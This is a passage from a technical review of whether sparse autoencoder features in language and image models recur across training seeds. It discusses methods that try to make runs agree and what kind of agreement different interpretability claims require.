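1. A latent in one run has no counterpart in another.
2. Both runs used the same model and data, so anything the model had learned was available to both.
3. If the model has learned something, every run will represent it with a similar latent.
4. The unshared latent therefore reflects nothing that the model learned, and is an artefact of its own run.

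The second step holds by design in most of these studies, but the first depends on how many runs researchers compare. A latent missing from one other run may appear in the next, so researchers need more than one comparison before calling it an artefact.

The third step is the weakest because it assumes that every run finds everything the model has learned and that every run represents it in the same way, and either assumption could be false.

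#### A run can miss a real feature

*When can an interpretability claim be trusted* (2026) compares dictionaries from three seeds with 384 known features. At the end of training, each dictionary had recovered only 22% to 33% of the features, and 55% of the features were recovered by at least one run but not by all three. The reported counts imply that a feature recovered by one run was missing from another more often than not. Some of the missing features were probably close to being recovered, because the latents closest to each feature had moved by about 20 degrees since the previous checkpoint. Still, these results contradict the assumption that every run finds every real feature.

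Barez and colleagues summarise the evidence as showing that frequent, clear features tend to be stable, while rare or context-specific ones vary between runs. A feature for country names in Supreme Court citations would be one of the rare or context-specific ones.

But if missed features explain all unstable latents, there must be many of them. Each GPT-2 SAE contains about 1,600 latents with at most a 5% chance of reappearing. If each represents a real feature that a run finds at most 5% of the time, the model must have at least $1{,}600 / 0.05 = 32{,}000$ such features, twice the width of the dictionary. If they fire on 0.18% of tokens, the average for unstable latents, about 58 of them would be present on each token, and a single run would capture about three. This is possible, because the SAEs leave 10.8% of the variance unexplained, but it is a strong claim about GPT-2. It seems more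 likely that missed features account for only some of the unstable latents.

#### Several decompositions may be valid

Two runs may also represent the same content with different latents. Leask and colleagues argue that SAE latents are not basic units, because a second SAE, trained on the decoder vectors of the first, can break them down. Paulo and Belrose likewise see SAEs as useful ways to divide activation space into categories that can be divided again. One run might have a latent for all legal citations, while another has separate latents for courts, countries and dates. All of these latents would still represent something in the model.

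This objection has some support, because some subspaces recur across runs even when single latents do not. But it applies only to the content the latents capture, not to how a run divides that content into individual latents. If another run would have divided it differently, the first run is no evidence that the model itself treats "country names in case citations" as a unit.

The objection also needs evidence in each case, because otherwise it could be used to explain away any mismatch. In the image models, Li's weighted sums of another run's latents rarely helped where the single match was poor. Each setting had 544 to 2,048 pairs with a decoder or encoder cosine of 0.7 or less, and the sums reproduced the effect of removing the first latent for at most 11 of them. So at least the simpler kinds of splitting and recombination seem rare.

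#### Stable latents may reflect the text

Another objection is that being shared does not show that a latent was learned. All runs use the same text, so they could agree on latents that merely track common words. Some of the stable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues describe respond to a single word or a small group of synonyms. If such latents count as learned only because they recur, recurrence is a poor standard for judging unshared latents.

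If the statistics of text were enough to produce stable latents, SAEs trained in the same way on the random GPT-2 should have produced them too, but they mostly did not. This is the best available evidence against that explanation.

The reply is incomplete because training also changes how a model represents individual tokens. A trained GPT-2 may give common words clearer or stronger directions, which would help SAEs find the same latents in every run. Those latents would depend on training but might still represent little more than the identity of a word. Heap and colleagues created an intermediate case by randomising all of a model's weights except those that convert tokens to vectors and back, but they did not measure agreement between seeds on it. If many latents were stable in that model, their stability could not depend on anything the layers in between had learned.

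## Training methods that aim for agreement

Several research groups have changed how they train SAEs so that different runs produce more similar dictionaries. Higher similarity doesn't always mean that the method works, because runs can also end up alike by starting alike. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) therefore distinguishes stability, which is agreement between runs at the end of training, from stabilization, which is convergence from independent starting points. Two runs that start with the same dictionary and hardly change it are stable, but their agreement is no evidence that the data lead training to that dictionary.

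### The dispute over Archetypal SAEs

The distinction comes from a critique of Archetypal SAEs, which Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Archetypal SAE* as a remedy for disagreement between runs. An ordinary SAE can point its decoder vectors anywhere. An Archetypal SAE has to build each one as a weighted average of typical activations, plus a small shift:

$$d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, c_j + s_i, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1, \quad \lVert s_i \rVert \le \delta$$

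The vectors $c_j$ are the centres of clusters that k-means finds in the activations. They stay fixed while training adjusts the weights $w_{ij}$ and the shifts $s_i$. The blog post *Archetypal SAEs* (2025) argues that decoder vectors tied to real data in this way can't drift in arbitrary directions.

On the image model DINOv2, the reported mean similarity of matched decoder vectors rose from 0.54 for TopK to 0.93, while explained variance fell only from 89.5% to 89.3%. Convex non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method that also builds its dictionary from data points, was equally consistent between runs but explained only 55% of the variance.

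However, the Archetypal runs all started with identical decoder vectors, although their encoders differed. In the published code, each latent starts at one cluster centre, and k-means returns the same centres every time. The Archetypal SAEs could therefore score well just by staying close to where they started, whereas the ordinary SAEs started with different random decoder vectors and had to converge.

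Brzozowski and Chung followed pairs of runs through training on Pythia-160M, using 4,096 latents and 50 million tokens. Ordinary TopK runs started far apart and reached an MMCS of about 0.83. Archetypal runs with the shared start stayed at about 1 throughout. When the Archetypal runs started from random weights and shifts, their MMCS rose from about 0.12 to only 0.65. The constraint did not help independent runs converge in this setting. It may even have slowed their convergence, although random weights could also be a poor starting point because they make each decoder vector a blend of many cluster centres.

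A second experiment separated the constraint from the shared start. The table converts the paper's distances to mean similarities under one-to-one matching.

| SAE and starting dictionary | DINOv2, similarity | DINOv2, explained variance | Pythia-160M, similarity | Pythia-160M, explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random | 0.567 | 0.573 | 0.800 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared centres | 0.757 | 0.542 | 0.830 | 0.758 |
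| TopK, shared centres | 0.932 | 0.570 | 0.888 | 0.914 |

An ordinary TopK SAE that started from the shared centres agreed better between runs than the Archetypal SAE and also reconstructed better. All the pairs of runs in the last two rows started with a similarity of 1 and moved apart during training, and the constrained runs moved further apart.

Brzozowski and Chung also found that the measure can overstate similarity when activations lie far from the origin, because the cluster centres then all point in roughly the same direction. The average cosine similarity between centres was 0.30 for DINOv2 and 0.36 for Pythia-160M, but about zero after they subtracted the mean activation. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised their activations, which would remove this effect, but their public code does not standardise them. If their published scores came from that code, the scores are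 probably inflated.

These experiments are small. The image test uses only pictures of rabbits, the language test uses one layer of one model, and neither tries other settings. The constraint also reduced explained variance much more on Pythia than Fel and colleagues reported for DINOv2, so the two papers may not have tested it under equally favourable conditions. But the main objection doesn't depend on these figures, because runs that share a starting dictionary cannot show convergence. Fel and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

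A shared initialization makes an analysis easier to repeat, as publishing the seed does. But researchers can mistake the resulting agreement for evidence about the model. The same risk applies to the Gemma Scope SAEs, which reportedly share one seed.

### Training runs together

The most direct way to make runs agree is to include agreement in the training objective. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) does this with mutual feature regularization, which trains several TopK SAEs in parallel and encourages them to learn similar latents. The reasoning is that a feature learned by several SAEs is more likely to be a real property of the input. Each SAE uses the transpose of its encoder as its decoder, which halves the number of weights to train. But Brzozowski and Chung point out in *Aligned Training* that training two SAEs instead of one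 doubles the training compute.

When two SAEs are trained together with a penalty for disagreeing, their agreement is hard to interpret, because the penalty encourages it whether or not the data favour the latents they share. Another pair, trained separately, could learn different latents, so comparing an SAE from one pair with an SAE from another would be more informative.

A method by Martin-Linares and Ling (2025) aligns successive runs by selecting, after each run, the latents that contribute most to the model's predictions and freezing their encoder vectors for the next run. Jedryszek and Crook report that with this method, a core of 197 out of about 65,000 latents persisted from one run to the next. The method causes some of this persistence directly, because it carries the frozen vectors forward.

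### Constraining the weights

Other methods keep the runs independent but restrict the weights they can learn. Aligned training, which Brzozowski and Chung propose as an alternative, requires the encoder vector $v$ and decoder vector $d$ of every latent to satisfy $v \cdot d = 1$. The value 1 comes from the case where an activation consists only of one latent's direction, $x = a\,d$. The latent then takes the value $a\,(v \cdot d)$, so it reconstructs $x$ exactly only if $v \cdot d = 1$. When several overlapping latents are active, 1 may not be the best value, because each latent also responds to the directions of the others.

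The method enforces the condition by writing the encoder vector as

$$v = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert^2} + p, \qquad p \perp d$$

and training $d$ and $p$. On Gemma-2 2B, with about 65,000 latents and $k = 20$, aligned TopK runs were more similar than ordinary ones throughout training. Aligned training also improved reconstruction in most comparisons and almost eliminated dead latents in ReLU SAEs. It adds no loss term and no setting to tune. Some of the gain in agreement may come from the reduction in dead latents.

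Jedryszek and Crook add an L2 penalty on the weights instead. They fix decoder vectors at unit length, so the penalty acts only on the encoder. Reconstruction should keep $v \cdot d$ close to 1, so the penalty probably acts mostly on $p$, the part that aligned training leaves free. In TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, it raised the strictly shared fraction of live latents from less than 2% to about 35%.

At $k = 40$, only 1,699 of the 16,384 latents survived, so the number of strictly shared latents rose much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with around 1,500 latents would learn similar ones, but they did not test this.

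The penalty also seemed to make latents more useful for steering, which means adding a latent's decoder vector to the model's activations to change the text it generates. The success rate was 6.3% for the ordinary SAE and 13.0% for the penalised one. However, these figures cover only latents with a valid explanation. All 300 latents sampled from the ordinary SAE had one, but only 185 of the 300 from the penalised SAE did. If the unexplained latents counted as failures, the penalised SAE's success rate would be 8.0%.

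### Removing particular ambiguities

Removing the first principal component before training makes the most influential latents more reproducible by eliminating one source of ambiguity. Other methods target the latents' order, overlap or sign.

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* imposes an order on the latents. As Gerasimov and colleagues describe it, the method trains longer and longer initial parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation. This can raise a similarity score by affecting the latents' directions, though not by fixing their order alone, because matching already ignores order. For example, training an autoencoder without a sparsity rule normally determines only the subspace its latents span. With the ordering requirement, the first latent must point along the direction of greatest variance, because it has to reconstruct as much as possible alone. Each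 later latent must then capture as much as possible of what remains.

Nested training does not guarantee that sparse dictionaries will agree between runs, however. In Song and colleagues' comparison, dictionaries trained with Matryoshka BatchTopK, which also uses nesting, agreed less between runs than those trained with ordinary BatchTopK.

In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) use cross-sample consistency regularization to try to prevent absorption. The method aims for the same latent to represent a feature wherever it occurs, so the consistency is between inputs rather than seeds.

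Suppose 100 tokens mention dogs and 20 of those mention labradors. The dog feature has strength 1 on all 100 tokens, and a labrador-specific feature has strength 1 on the 20, in a perpendicular direction. With a separate latent for each feature, the activations add up to 120. With absorption, the labrador latent represents both features on the 20 labrador tokens, where it needs the value $\sqrt{2}$, and the dog latent fires only on the other 80. The sum falls to about 108, so an L1 penalty favours absorption. TopK does too, because each labrador token then needs one active latent instead of two.

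C²R instead squares each latent's activations, sums the squares over the batch and takes the square root. For the two separate latents, the total is $\sqrt{100} + \sqrt{20} = 14.5$, but with absorption it rises to $\sqrt{80} + \sqrt{40} = 15.3$. The penalty applies to each latent and its nearest neighbour in the dictionary, weighted by their squared cosine similarity, so it hardly affects unrelated latents.

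Jin and colleagues prove that the penalty discourages absorption only when absorption exceeds a certain degree. Of the 4,555 pairs with absorption that they checked, 88.1% met this condition. They report less splitting and absorption without a loss in reconstruction. The penalty might also help different seeds agree by favouring one way of dividing a hierarchy over another. But absorption and disagreement between seeds don't always go together. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training worsened absorption but increased overlap between runs.

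Nelson and colleagues designed iSAE around the conditions under which theory says that two runs must agree. They made three changes to the TopK SAE:

- Ordinary latents cannot be negative, so a dictionary often needs two latents with nearly opposite directions. iSAE keeps the $k$ values that are largest in absolute size, so one latent can represent both.
- Training favours dictionaries in which the latents that occur together are close to perpendicular. This leaves fewer ways to divide an activation among them.
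- A more powerful encoder replaces the usual almost linear one, which may be too simple to find the best code.

Nelson and colleagues report that iSAE reconstructs better and is more stable than TopK, but the more powerful encoder did not make dictionaries agree better on Pythia-160M.

### Solving for each code

Instead of improving the encoder, Choi and colleagues remove it. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), repeats three steps:

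1. With the dictionary fixed, an iterative algorithm finds the best non-negative code for each activation under an L1 penalty.
2. The method keeps the latents that this code uses but recalculates their values without the penalty, which corrects the shrinkage that the penalty causes.
3. With the codes fixed, it updates the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error, plus a penalty on latents that are active together and point in very similar directions.

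Poor codes push the dictionary in the wrong direction during training, so better codes should lead to better dictionaries. Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six types of SAE on two image models and two language models, using three widths and three levels of sparsity. With ConSDL, matched decoder vectors had an average similarity of 0.84, which is 17.6% higher than the average for the six SAEs. The activations of matched latents had an average correlation of 0.78, which is 35.9% higher.

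The average includes some weak methods, so comparing ConSDL with the best competitor is a stricter test. Against the strongest SAE on each measure, ConSDL improves consistency by 1.9% for dictionaries and 13.3% for activations. Its main advantage is therefore that the same latents fire on the same inputs more consistently across runs, while the dictionaries are only slightly more alike. Its reconstruction was about as good as that of the other methods.

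Choi and colleagues also tested which steps matter, using dictionaries of 12,288 latents with about 110 to 130 active at a time. A latent is a duplicate if its decoder vector is highly similar to that of another latent in the same dictionary.

| Version | CLIP, similarity between runs | CLIP, duplicates | Pythia-160M, similarity between runs | Pythia-160M, duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving for codes only | 0.84 | 9,270 | 0.29 | 2,144 |
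| With recalculated values | 0.85 | 5,564 | 0.84 | 3,191 |
| With the similarity penalty | 0.70 | 56 | 0.30 | 239 |
| Full method | 0.78 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 |

On Pythia, removing the encoder and solving only for the codes left 9,767 latents dead. Recalculating the values as well prevented this. On both models, some versions had higher agreement than the full method, but they contained thousands of duplicates, and their scores fell when Choi and colleagues removed these. Choosing the version with the highest score would therefore give a more redundant dictionary.

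The disadvantage of ConSDL is that it needs more computation than an ordinary SAE. It has to solve an optimization problem for every activation, while an ordinary SAE computes the code in one pass through its encoder. Choi and colleagues tested only small models, so it is unclear whether the gains would persist in models with billions of parameters.

### Pooling latents from many runs

Gerasimov and colleagues combine several GPT-2 SAEs without changing how each one is trained. They collect the SAEs' decoder vectors, remove near-duplicates and estimate how likely each remaining vector is to reappear in a new run. The 16,384 vectors with the highest estimates form the starting dictionary of a new SAE, which they train briefly.

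The new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and did about as well on SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs. Starting from the least likely vectors gave much worse reconstruction, and a random selection from the pool fell in between. A modest number of source runs was enough to replace most of the unstable latents, but the method still requires training several SAEs to obtain one.

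Unlike the centres in the Archetypal SAEs, the pooled latents were chosen because they had already recurred in runs with different starting weights. But two new SAEs built from the same pool would start from the same dictionary, so a fair comparison would need a separate pool for each.

Pooling also cannot fill the dictionary with stable latents, defined as those that recur in at least 95% of runs. Each ordinary run contained about 8,600 of them, so the whole pool should contain only about 9,000 different ones. The other 7,000 or so places in the dictionary must go to latents that recur less reliably. Selecting latents by how often they recur also excludes any real features that most runs miss. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that their result does not show that a single training run could be as stable without losing reconstruction quality.

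### Agreement on the wrong features

Even if runs from independent starting points converge on the same features, those features may not be the right ones. Principal component analysis (PCA), for example, finds the direction of greatest variance in the data, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. Unless some of these variances are equal, the data determine every direction up to its sign, so all runs on the same data agree. But because the directions are all perpendicular, there cannot be more of them than there are dimensions. If a model stores more features than it has dimensions, PCA cannot find them all.

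In an experiment by Fel and colleagues, higher agreement between runs did not bring better object detection. They made collages of four objects, passed them through four image models and trained dictionaries on the activations. They then measured how accurately the best single latent for each object indicated whether the object was present. Average accuracy was 80% to 83% for PCA, depending on the model, and 81% to 83% for TopK SAEs, although PCA runs agree far more than TopK runs. Both scores are unimpressive, because always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time with 9 possible objects and 80% of the time with 20, the smallest and largest sets in the experiment.

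Archetypal SAEs averaged 95% to 96%, so they may be better at finding these objects, although their agreement between runs is not evidence that they are.

Choi and colleagues found a strong correlation between agreement and recovery of the true dictionary on artificial data, but only across the methods they compared. PCA could agree across runs without recovering the true dictionary, and so could a method that started every run from the same dictionary and hardly changed it. Runs of a method that aims for agreement must therefore converge from independent starting points and, on data with known features, converge on those features. ConSDL did well on both tests with artificial data. The true features of language models are unknown, so researchers can run only the first test on them directly.

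## Consistency as a requirement for interpretability claims

Only some interpretability claims need agreement between runs. Song and colleagues argue that the field should treat such agreement as an essential criterion for SAEs. Paulo and Belrose see an SAE as one useful way to divide up activations, and there may be others.

### The case for prioritising consistency

Song and colleagues first argue that if every training run produces a different dictionary, other researchers will struggle to replicate an explanation or a circuit found in one of them. Researchers who download the original SAE can repeat every experiment exactly, but this checks only the analysis, because they will also reproduce any result that was an accident of that training run. Sharing the weights is therefore enough to verify claims about that SAE, but not claims about the language model.

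Their next premise is that interpretation work should carry over between runs. For two Pythia SAEs that share 42% of their 32,768 latents, the explanations of about 13,800 latents would carry over, and the other 19,000 would need new ones. However, language models can now write these explanations automatically, and researchers who use a public SAE may never retrain it. Experiments on individual latents are harder to repeat, so the premise still has some force, but it concerns saving work rather than whether the interpretations are correct. It also requires only a reliable match for each latent of interest, not a high average over the dictionary.

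Song and colleagues point out that if a company publishes a dictionary and its explanations but not the training texts, outsiders can't check the explanations against those texts. If a latent recurred across runs, that would at least suggest it is not an accident. It would not show that the explanation is right, though, and outsiders would have to trust the company's account of the other runs unless it published those too.

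The last premise concerns circuits, which here are sets of latents whose influences on each other explain a behaviour. Song and colleagues argue that a circuit is suspect if its latents change from run to run. But the conclusion drawn from a circuit may not depend on its exact latents. If one run has a single latent for percent signs and another splits it in two, the circuits will differ, yet both could show that the model passes information about percent signs from one layer to the next. Song and colleagues reply that such conclusions are hard to validate when the latents change between runs. This is a good reason to test whether a conclusion holds with a different dictionary, but it is not evidence that the conclusion would fail that test.

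Song and colleagues conclude that researchers should routinely report an agreement score such as PW-MCC, ideally broken down by firing frequency. They accept that exploring a single run has value, but want researchers to state and verify a level of stability when making claims about causes or safety. They respond to the suggestion that the field will converge on consistent methods anyway by arguing that instability is still under-reported, even in widely used methods.

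Song and colleagues' premises support reporting agreement more strongly than maximising it. They also recommend using PW-MCC to choose settings such as $k$, because reconstruction keeps improving as $k$ grows and so never indicates a best value. But runs can score well because they started from the same dictionary or contain thousands of duplicates, so choosing SAEs by PW-MCC alone could favour shared starting points and duplication.

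### The pragmatic view

Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not as a complete list of the features that the model truly uses. Separate runs learn different sets of latents, so either the model has no single true decomposition or SAEs don't reliably recover it.

Disagreement between runs is not enough to identify its cause. There may be no unique decomposition, or current SAEs may fail to find it. Wide TopK SAEs failed in this way on artificial data with known features. Paulo and Belrose also mention evidence that some features are not linear, in which case each run might learn a different linear approximation. Song and colleagues expect better training to make runs more consistent.

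A pragmatist has to show that a decomposition is useful, but not that it is unique. The evidence of usefulness is mixed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites one study in which classifiers built on SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression, and another in which steering with SAEs worked less well than prompting.

Pragmatists also need several seeds to compare methods. Barez and colleagues point out that if the difference between two types of SAE is smaller than the difference between two seeds of the same type, it may have nothing to do with the type. They add that few comparisons have accounted for this rigorously.

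Each side concedes some points to the other. Song and colleagues admit that making every latent recur is hard with real data, and that other measures may suit other notions of agreement. Paulo and Belrose report that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agree more than TopK SAEs, that longer training increases overlap, and that widely shared latents have better explanations on average. Their remark that SAEs seem to diverge with scale now looks too general, because later studies found that the effect of width depends on the model and layer. Barez and colleagues combine the two positions by recommending that researchers report stability across seeds and describe an SAE's latents as one valid approximate decomposition.

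### Which claims need which agreement

*From Plato to Aristotle* offers a useful way to think about such requirements, although it compares the representations of whole models. One criterion of agreement is stronger than another if every pair of models that meets it also meets the other. Agreement is reliable at level $1-\delta$ if two independently trained models meet the criterion with probability at least $1-\delta$. Claims based on SAEs differ in the criterion they need:

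| Claim | What has to agree between runs | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| "This direction steers the model" | Nothing | Tests on new prompts and comparison with other directions |
| "This latent is a unit of the model" | The latent's direction, firing and effects | Evidence that the runs do not share an artefact |
| "This circuit explains the behaviour" | The conclusion, but not necessarily the latents | Tests that the circuit is necessary and sufficient |
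| "The model has these features and no others" | The whole dictionary | Evidence that nothing is missing |

Researchers can test a steering claim within one run, because a decoder vector is a direction in the model's activation space. If adding the vector changes the text as predicted, and adding random vectors of the same length does not, the result holds however the vector was found. Song and colleagues list steering among the techniques that assume consistent latents. That seems too strict for one tested direction, but it is right for a general claim such as "SAEs provide good steering directions", which also covers untested runs.

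A steering vector can also be more stable than the circuit it is built from. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds steering vectors for Gemma-2 2B by averaging the decoder vectors of the latents in a circuit. The study drew its example texts at random twice and compared the resulting circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. For toxic text, the index was 0.77 and the steering vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.90. For sycophancy, the circuits overlapped less (0.58), but the vectors were even more similar (0.97). The SAEs stayed the same, so the experiment shows only that such vectors can remain similar when the examples change.

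A claim that a latent is a unit of the model requires that the latent recur across training runs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses recurrence to test whether a latent is "real". A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. In two transcoders trained on Gemma 3 4B from different seeds, more than half of the shared latents corresponded to individual neurons under most settings, and wider transcoders added few new stable latents. The latents that pass the test are therefore often units that the model's architecture already defines. This supports calling them real, but a researcher could have found them by looking at the neurons.

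The claim that a model has certain features and no others is the hardest to support, because two identical dictionaries could both lack the same features. The overlap between dictionaries is also a poor guide to how many features are missing. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. For the two Pythia SAEs, the same calculation gives $32{,}768 / 0.42 \approx 78{,}000$ features. But nine runs contained about 103,000 latents with no counterpart in any other run, so the estimate is far too low if each of these represents a separate feature. The calculation assumes that every feature is equally easy to find, but reappearance probabilities vary widely. The part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct may also contain further features. Claims that some computation in a model involves no feature for deception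 face all these problems.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) examines 186 claims in 50 papers and finds that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. The paper attributes this to the field's unsettled terminology rather than to unreliable findings.

### Whether circuits survive a change of dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li tested how much of a circuit carries over between seeds. An attribution graph connects the latents of SAEs at two successive layers. Each entry states how strongly a small change in an earlier latent's value affects a later latent's encoder score, the number that determines whether the latent ranks among the top $k$. If $D$ contains the earlier SAE's decoder vectors, $E$ the later SAE's encoder vectors and $J$ the slopes of the model's computation between the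 two layers, the graph is

$$W = E J D$$

Two runs can have equivalent graphs without sharing a single latent. Suppose that weighted sums of run B's vectors reproduce all of run A's. For the decoder vectors, this means that $D_A = D_B M$, where the matrix $M$ contains the weights. For the encoder vectors, another matrix of weights $N$ gives $E_A = N E_B$. Substituting both into the formula for A's graph leaves

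$$W_A = N\,W_B\,M$$

so A's graph follows exactly from B's.

Li fitted sparse, non-negative versions of $M$ and $N$ for the Pythia-70M SAEs with 16,384 latents. The score is the share of A's graph, measured by the sum of its squared entries, that the transferred graph reproduces. An exact match scores 1, and an empty graph scores 0. The table gives averages over 30 ordered pairs of runs with different seeds.

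| Part of A's graph | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All latents | One-to-one matching | 0.22 |
| All latents | Sparse combinations | 0.57 |
| A's active latents | Sparse combinations of all B's latents | 0.85 |
| A's active latents | Sparse combinations of B's active latents | 0.47 |

Sparse combinations reproduce far more of the graph than one-to-one matching does. Only 20% of A's decoder vectors had a single vector in B that fit them. In Li's experiments on image models, combining latents rarely produced a match where single latents had failed, but those combinations also had to fire at the right times, whereas here only the directions have to combine.

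The score falls from 0.85 to 0.47 when B's graph includes only active latents, as attribution graphs usually do. Suppose a latent in A corresponds to 0.8 times one latent in B plus 0.6 times another. If the second ranks 33rd on some token and only 32 can be active, the graph omits it. Such near misses account for most of the drop in score. Adding back the tenth of inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the drop, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11%. Comparing only active latents can therefore make two runs look more different than they are.

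Even so, these scores compare the entries of graphs, not conclusions about behaviour. In another of Li's tests, the graph that predicted latent values more accurately was worse at predicting behaviour. An ordinary attribution graph assumes that an intervention leaves the set of active latents unchanged. Li's margin graph instead predicts the new encoder scores and selects the top $k$ again. On a public pair of Pythia-70M SAEs, this reduced the median error in the predicted change of latent values from 74% to 12% of the true change. But when Li used those values to predict how removing a latent affects subject–verb agreement, the margin graph's average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.237 for predicting no effect at all. This was one task and one pair of SAEs, but it means that the similarity between two graphs need not match the similarity between the explanations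 of behaviour they lead to.

*PhysSAE* claims more directly that a conclusion is stable even though the latents are not. The study trained three networks on each of six equations, then three SAEs with 512 latents on each network. Matched latents had a mean cosine similarity of 0.353, and only 1.5% exceeded 0.7. Random directions in this 128-dimensional space would score up to about 0.27, so the dictionaries agreed only slightly more than chance.

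The study then removed the latents that correlated best with physical quantities such as a solution's gradient. It measured localisation as the smallest fraction of space and time that contains 80% of the change in the network's output. This fraction averaged 0.32 for SAE latents and 0.59 for principal components, so the latents had more localised effects. The paper reports that localisation was stable across networks and concludes that it is a property of the network rather than of any particular SAE.

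The evidence for that conclusion is weak. All the interventions used the first of each network's three SAEs, so the study never compared localisation between SAEs for the same network. The paper reports a spread between networks below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the table it cites lists spreads of 0.11 to 0.33, and those may also include differences between physical quantities.

The measure itself also makes the contrast less surprising. The output is a linear function of the activations that the SAEs were trained on, so removing a latent with value $z(x,t)$ and decoder vector $d$ changes the output by

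$$\Delta u(x,t) = z(x,t)\, W_{\text{out}}\, d$$

Only the latent's activation $z$ varies over space and time, so the effect is exactly as localised as the latent's firing. The direction of the decoder vector $d$ affects the size of the change but not where it happens. Two SAEs with unrelated decoder vectors could therefore have similar localisation simply because the L1 penalty makes latents fire sparsely in both.

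Fixing the dictionary would not by itself make circuit claims reliable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared defensible ways of analysing the same model on the same task. Two analyses picked at random led to different claims 73% of the time. The most common claim, at 41%, was that a distributed circuit in the early layers produced the behaviour. The next, at 28%, was that a sparse circuit in the late layers did. Even with the possible claims reduced to two, pairs still disagreed 39.5% of the time.

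Testing a circuit claim requires repeating the circuit analysis with a second dictionary and checking whether it leads to the same explanation of the behaviour, and none of these experiments does that.

### What to report

Barez and colleagues recommend reporting reconstruction loss and the shares of dead and duplicate latents alongside stability across seeds. Their stability score is the average similarity over all pairs of runs, using any measure of similarity between two sets of latents or circuits. For a circuit claim, the similarity could be 1 if two runs lead to the same conclusion and 0 if they don't. Barez and colleagues also want researchers to separate findings that hold in every run from those specific to one seed, and to publish both.

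*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) recommends resampling the input data at least 100 times and suggests a minimum average Jaccard index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. The *CircuitSteer* circuits would fall below that threshold, although their steering vectors barely changed. A threshold for overlap between circuit components can therefore be too strict when the claim is only about an intervention.

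A sufficient report on an SAE would state the number of seeds, what differed between the runs, the matching rule, the chance level, and the results broken down by firing frequency.

The number of seeds should depend on the claim. Two or three runs may give a good estimate of average agreement, but a claim about one latent needs many more. If a latent recurs in all of $m$ independent runs, the 95% lower confidence limit for its reappearance probability is $0.05^{1/m}$. This limit is 22% for two runs and 69% for eight, and it reaches 95% at 59 runs. If a researcher picked the latent because it had recurred, the test needs new runs.

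The report should also say whether the runs differed in their initial weights, their data order or both. Plotting agreement throughout training would show whether the runs started from the same dictionary. Brzozowski and Chung point out that runs that did so can't be used to test convergence.

A report should use more than one matching rule and define which latents count as live. Jedryszek and Crook count a latent as live if its encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.1. Few latents lie near that cutoff, so its exact value hardly matters. For work that removes latents from a model, Li suggests also reporting how many matched pairs have the same effect on the output.

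The chance level should be calculated with the same matching rule as the score, ideally with a randomly initialised model as another control, as in Gerasimov and colleagues. Results by firing frequency matter because an average over the dictionary can hide poor agreement among rare latents, which may be the ones a safety researcher cares about.

Barez and colleagues warn that a full evaluation may take too many resources for large studies and that many thresholds have no theoretical basis. Public releases could reduce the work by including more than one seed. Li trained new SAEs for the attribution graphs after finding no public release with a second seed. Paulo and Belrose published the checkpoints of all their runs, so others can compare those seeds without training anything.
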